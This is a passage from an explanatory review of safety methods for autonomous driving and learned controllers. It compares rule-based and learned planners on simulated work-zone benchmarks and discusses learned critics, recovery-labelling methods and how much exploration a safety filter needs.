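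The complete system also lost less performance in unfamiliar scenes. SparseDriveV2 alone completed 74.0 per cent of the standard routes and 52.7 per cent of the changed ones. With AutoAgent0, the figures were 85.7 and 81.0 per cent. The recovery manoeuvres do not depend on the policy's training data, which may explain why the gap narrowed. But the system also includes newly trained detectors for pedestrians and stationary obstacles, so part of the gain may come from better perception.

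On a second benchmark, NavSafe-∞, success rose from 48.8 to 63.6 per cent, while the comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0. The vision-language model also takes seconds to reach a decision, which is too slow when a child steps out in front of the car but may be acceptable when the car is waiting at a blocked road.

### Hand-written rules in work zones

Planners can also be built from rules. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) tested how well rule-based and learned planners handle roadworks. The tests used 2,201 simulated work-zone scenes from 17 American cities, reconstructed from dashcam videos with vehicles, cones and barriers in their measured positions. Every planner received these positions directly, so poor vision cannot explain the failures. The learned planners had trained on ordinary driving from another dataset.

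The score, out of 100, combines safety, progress, comfort and keeping to the permitted route. For work zones, Ghosh and colleagues counted only the lanes along the human driver's route as permitted.

| Planner | Type | Score | Scenes with a collision | Scenes outside the permitted lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.0% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% | 30.9% |
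| Pluto, learned part only | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% | 23.4% |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53.0 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Pluto with rule-based safety check | Hybrid | 57.5 | 4.7% | 17.8% |

The two versions of Pluto make the most useful comparison because they share a learned planner. Adding the rules raised the score by almost 25 points and more than halved the collisions. PDM-Closed had the fewest collisions, but Ghosh and colleagues describe it as very conservative. It cannot change lanes, so it makes little progress where cones direct traffic into the next lane, and it left the permitted lanes in more than a quarter of scenes.

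Learned controllers can also be very cautious. PlanTF seldom collided, largely because it barely moved. After training on work zones from a single city, it made much more progress but left the permitted lanes more often. Adding more cities reduced that problem, with most of the improvement coming from the first ten, which is what one would expect if thin data had caused part of the weakness. Even after training on all 17 cities, however, PlanTF only matched Diffusion Planner, at less than half the score of the rules.

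The scenes probably leave out some of the hardest roadworks, because Ghosh and colleagues kept a scene only if the human driver's path scored above 90 in the simulator. That score penalizes hard braking and sharp swerves even when they are necessary. They note that nobody knows how well these scores predict performance on real roads.

The simplest rule is to avoid the hazard entirely, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway trips. This requires no training data from the hazard, but it means offering no service there.

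### A critic that learns from the same thin data

Learned safeguards may fail in the same situations as the policy. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous error in one near-hazard encounter in 100, and a critic misses one such error in ten. If the two fail independently, an error gets through once in 1,000 encounters. But if the training data for both lacks examples of the same situations, the critic might miss half of the policy's errors, and an error would get through once in 200 encounters.

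Recovery RL and Agile But Safe address this by giving the critic far more dangerous examples than the task would normally produce. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) automate the collection of such examples in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*. After a crash in simulation, only the final action is certainly dangerous, but the crash may already have been unavoidable several steps earlier, for instance if the agent was moving too fast to stop. Their method therefore starts a second agent from those uncertain states, with the sole task of surviving. The action that led to a state counts as safe if the second agent survives for a set number of steps, and as dangerous if it fails repeatedly.

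A network then learns from these labels which actions to rule out in each state. The second agent repeatedly starts close to failure, so it keeps producing near-hazard examples even after the first agent has learned to avoid the area. The network's restrictions apply only part of the time early in training, when it still makes many mistakes, and apply more often as its accuracy improves. In simulated mazes with obstacles, agents trained this way generally earned more reward in fewer rounds than agents trained with PPO alone.

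The method needs a simulator that can return to any chosen state, and it cannot label hazards that the simulator lacks. It also labels an escapable state as dangerous if the second agent is not skilled enough to escape. Hand-written rules do not need examples of danger, but they still depend on perception, as shown by AutoAgent0's improvement when given exact simulator data.

### Learning about a hazard while avoiding it

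The other main objection is that caution worsens the shortage of data near hazards. A policy that avoids a hazard records little data there, so its estimates stay poor and it stays cautious. Intrinsic fear stores old dangerous examples, which preserves what the agent already knows but adds nothing new. The problem is clearest in offline pessimism, where a penalty for missing data can remain until someone else collects the data.

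Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, show that a safeguard may need less information than this objection implies. They start with a nominal policy, the controller an engineer would use if safety were no concern. The safeguard replaces the policy's action with the nearest one it classifies as safe. To work perfectly, it must correctly classify the nearest truly safe action and every unsafe action that is at least as close. They call these unsafe actions the critical set, and prove that the safeguard still works perfectly if it misclassifies any other actions.

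For example, suppose the nominal action is 0.5 and only actions of 0.6 or more are safe. The safeguard must accept 0.6 and reject everything from 0.4 up to but not including 0.6. It can wrongly accept 0.2 or wrongly reject 0.75, because the agent will choose 0.6, which is closer to 0.5 than either. An agent that follows its nominal policy as far as the safeguard allows will keep testing the actions that matter, so it does not have to explore the rest.

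A test of the idea used a simulated hovering craft whose state and action were each a single number. The agent began with a cautious estimate of what was safe and expanded it over 20 short episodes, 196 steps in all. It failed four times, the last in episode 15. The safe set it learned omitted 43 per cent of the safe combinations of state and action. Yet the agent's actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of only 2 per cent of the full range, and by at most 10 per cent. When the nominal policy chose actions at random, almost every safe action mattered, and the learned set omitted only 9 per cent of the safe combinations.

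The result only partly answers the objection. The agent learned the boundary by crossing it four times, which would be unacceptable for a car in traffic. A system with one state variable also has a much shorter boundary to explore than a robot on a staircase. The critical set moves whenever the nominal policy changes, so a controller that is still learning may have to test new parts of the boundary after each update.
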